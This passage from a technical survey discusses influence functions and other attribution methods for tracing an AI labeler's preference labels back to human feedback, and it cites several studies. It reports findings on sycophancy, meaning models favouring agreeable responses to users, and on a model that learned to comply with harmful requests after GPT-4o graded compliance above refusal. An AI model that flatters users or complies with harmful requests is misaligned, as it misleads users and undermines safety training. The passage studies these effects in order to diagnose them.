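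Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) got a weaker result from retraining in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, without the posts themselves. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst influence scores raised accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

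The same study found that the full influence formula was worse than a simpler one, gradient similarity, at identifying the most helpful pairs. Gradient similarity leaves out the inverse Hessian and only measures whether two examples move the parameters in the same direction. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model to random guessing, while removing the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. The influence estimate had evidently missed many of the labels the reward model depended on.

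Both studies trace a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs back to its training data, rather than tracing the labels a language model produces. Their method would need little change to trace labels if the reward model itself did the labeling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $r(A) - r(B)$ is the reward model's log-odds for A over B, so researchers could put this difference into the formula and trace one label to the human labels behind it. Neither study does this. Most RLAIF labelers are also chat models, which have a longer and more complicated training history than reward models.

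#### Looking for sycophancy in the data

Another approach is to look for a pattern in the human labels and ask whether it could explain models' behavior. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophancy. An AI grader scored how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In an earlier check, the grader matched the majority judgment of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 responses.

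Preferred responses were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. On moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but reversed to −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A labeler trained on one dataset could therefore learn a tendency to favor agreeable responses that it wouldn't learn from another.

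This part of the study describes the datasets and does not estimate what any reward model or labeler learned from them. A small gap in the labels could have a large effect or no effect on a trained model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can increase without human preference labels in the training data. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using rubrics that told an AI judge to reward values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with matching rubrics that suppressed the same values. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, anyone who finds sycophancy in a policy trained on AI labels would have to rule out the rubric as the cause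 before attributing it to recycled human feedback.

#### From a policy back to its AI labels

The closest work to tracing AI labels covers a later stage, where the labels shape a policy. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its DPO training used 378,341 preference pairs, with responses written by twenty language models and graded by GPT-4o. The trained model complied with harmful requests in 7.6% of responses when the requests ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, which the model almost never did before DPO.

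The researchers compared activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They did the same with answers to 150 harmful prompts, subtracting the non-compliant answer's activations from the compliant one's, and averaged the results. They then ranked the preference pairs by how similar in direction their differences were to this average. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were responses to harmful requests in which GPT-4o had graded compliance above refusal.

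Such a ranking is only a guess about causes, so Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs. They compared their method with a gradient-based one and with a language model that rated how toxic the responses were. The table shows how often each retrained model complied.

| Pairs removed | Random | Gradients | Toxicity ratings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
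| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

With the gradient ranking, removing 30,000 pairs worked worse than removing 12,000. Adding up the effects of single pairs would predict this result poorly. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since random removals gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%.

Keeping the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations but reversing their labels lowered compliance to 1.7%. The responses were unchanged, so the direction of the verdicts mattered. Reversing 30,000 random labels lowered compliance only to 5.0%. The source of the responses also mattered. Removing every pair whose preferred response came from one of four overrepresented models lowered compliance to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking used to choose the models.

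Xiao and Aranguri traced a policy's behavior to particular AI labels. It is unclear why GPT-4o preferred compliance in those pairs. The model may have applied the grading rubric too literally, or repeated a preference it learned from human feedback. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the labels back to GPT-4o's own training data, because the company hasn't released that data or the model's weights.

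No published study seems to have traced an AI labeler's preference labels back to the human feedback it was trained on, although a limited search could have missed one.

### Feedback that passes through several stages

Human labels usually reach an RLHF-tuned labeler indirectly. They train a reward model with parameters $\varphi$, whose scores then train the labeler, with parameters $\theta$. To estimate how removing some human labels would change an AI label, we have to multiply the effects:

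$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_\theta f^{\top}\;\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \varphi}\;\Delta\varphi.$$

The last term, the change in the reward model, comes from the same kind of calculation that Min and colleagues made. The middle term, how the finished labeler responds to a small change in the reward model, is much harder to calculate.

If removing some human labels lowers the reward gap between A and B by 0.2, and $\tau$ is 0.5, an ideal policy's log-odds of writing A instead of B fall by 0.4. But a labeler chooses by writing "1" or "2" in reply to a labeling prompt, and RLHF may never have rewarded it for that. Its verdicts change because the model uses the same parameters to write chat responses and to judge them. The calculation for an ideal policy doesn't cover this indirect effect.

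Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, but in online reinforcement learning the policy generates the data it learns from, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Snapshot of Influence*. Removing a human label changes the reward model slightly, so the policy generates different responses in the next round, learns from those, and drifts further from the original run. Hu and colleagues warn that if a method ignores this feedback loop, its errors may compound exponentially over the rounds. They also think Data Shapley and other methods based on retraining require too much computation in this setting.

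One solution is to analyze one training round at a time, treating the data the policy has just collected as fixed and measuring how far each record pushes the policy toward a chosen action or a higher reward. Researchers tested this in simulated games, driving and walking, and used a filtering method based on it in RLHF for a language model. The analysis can identify which responses changed an AI labeler in a given round, but it doesn't trace those changes to the human labels behind the reward or measure their effects on later rounds.

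#### Two supervised stages

Attribution across two stages is easier when both use fixed data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, traced a fine-tuned model's answers to its pretraining text. They treat fine-tuning as though it included a penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{pt}\|^2$, for moving away from the pretrained parameters $\theta_{pt}$. Differentiating the condition for the minimum shows how much of a change in pretraining survives:

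$$d\theta_{ft} = \alpha\,(H_{ft} + \alpha I)^{-1}\, d\theta_{pt}.$$

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the fraction of the change that survives is $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$. Bao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to at most 0.0001. At 0.0001, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 0.01% of the change, while a direction with curvature 0.00001 keeps 91%. Pretraining therefore matters most in directions that the fine-tuning data constrain weakly. This may help explain why the reward models kept their inherited preferences for "Freedom" and "Love".

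Bao and colleagues omit the leading factor $\alpha$ from their influence formula. This doesn't change the ranking of documents, because the factor is the same for all of them, but it would matter to anyone measuring the size of an effect.

They tested the formula on BLOOMZ-560m, a small multilingual model. When the model answered a question about a fact, they checked whether the formula ranked sentences stating that fact above other sentences. With suitable settings, the formula did better than a single-stage formula and a search for shared words, though it was far from perfect. They didn't check it by retraining the model.

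In a case study, a larger model, dolly-v2-3b, answered that fortune cookies come from China, but the article with the highest influence on this answer stated that they are not a tradition in China. A human label could likewise have a high influence on an AI label without favoring the same kind of response.

This method would suit a labeler trained on human labels with DPO much better than one trained with reinforcement learning, because DPO keeps the pairs fixed and the human labels train the labeler directly.

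#### Following the training run

The formulas so far assume that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large models. Trajectory-based methods avoid this assumption by following the recorded training run. If the model used an example at step $s$ of $T$, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that step is

$$\Delta f \approx \eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla \ell(\theta_s).$$

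Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. The product carries the small disturbance from step $s$ through the rest of training, where later batches may shrink it or leave it in place.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by actually repeating the training with single examples left out of one step. Existing methods assume a simple optimizer called SGD, although developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts its steps according to past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlations between estimated and true effects were:

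| Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer improved the estimates at every learning rate, but they were still poor at the highest one. Errors also grow with the number of training steps after the example. This makes recycled feedback harder to trace, because the human labels may have entered the reward model long before the labeler finished training. The correlations in the table come from a single supervised stage, and estimates would probably be worse for a chain with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

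### Who could do it, and how to check the result

The access that researchers need depends on how far back they want to trace a label.

| Link to estimate | Access required |
|---|---|
| Human labels to a reward model | Its weights and preference data |
| Human labels to a labeler trained with DPO | Weights before and after DPO, and the preference data |
| Human labels to a labeler through reinforcement learning | The above for the reward model, plus labeler checkpoints and the responses and scores from each round |
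| Pretraining text to a labeler | Weights from both stages, the pretraining corpus and the later training data |

Trajectory-based methods also need the order of the batches, the optimizer settings and many intermediate checkpoints. Someone who can only query a hosted chatbot has none of this, and downloading a model's weights isn't enough without its training data.

The pretraining corpus is probably too large to search completely, even with full access to it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls computing influence over all the pretraining data intractable and uses a sample of 5 million documents. Xiao and Aranguri's gradient method took 128 hours on an H100 chip to rank 378,341 pairs. As a rough estimate, 20 billion documents at that rate would take nearly 7 million hours, or about $17 million at their price of $2.50 an hour.

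In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to approximate gradient-based rankings, which made scoring 18 to 35 times faster. The model performs much worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on and inherits any errors in the gradient estimates it learned from.

The OLMo models come closest to meeting the requirements. Xiao and Aranguri describe them as the only recent, competitive open family whose developer releases the post-training data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints. But GPT-4o graded OLMo 2's preference pairs, so researchers can't trace any human feedback behind those grades. They could get around this by taking the pre-DPO checkpoint, training it on a public set of human preference labels, and using the result as a labeler. They would then have every human label from that stage, although the demonstrations used in earlier training might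 still reflect some feedback.

Comparing such a labeler with its checkpoint from before DPO would measure the combined effect of all the human labels, without an influence function. Attribution is useful for finer questions, such as which raters, instructions or kinds of response caused a difference between the two checkpoints.

Researchers should check those finer estimates by retraining without the labels in question, provided the claim is about removing them. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing data, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify a conclusion about another. They also discuss a study of toxic text in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents cut it by 33%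 but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text.

A reasonable test would remove groups of several sizes, some chosen by influence and some at random, and compare the predicted changes in log-odds with the actual changes. Researchers should report the size of the error as well as the rank correlation, because estimates can have the right sign but the wrong size. In the ten-item example, the estimates for feedback and text both have the right sign, but one is 40% too small and the other is 60% too small.

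Researchers would also need enough training runs to separate an effect from chance. Suppose that removing a group of labels lowers the log-odds for one pair by 0.2, and that the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3 across identical training runs. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.05, researchers would need 72 runs with the labels and 72 without. To measure a general pattern, such as a preference for lists, they can average over many pairs and may need far fewer runs.
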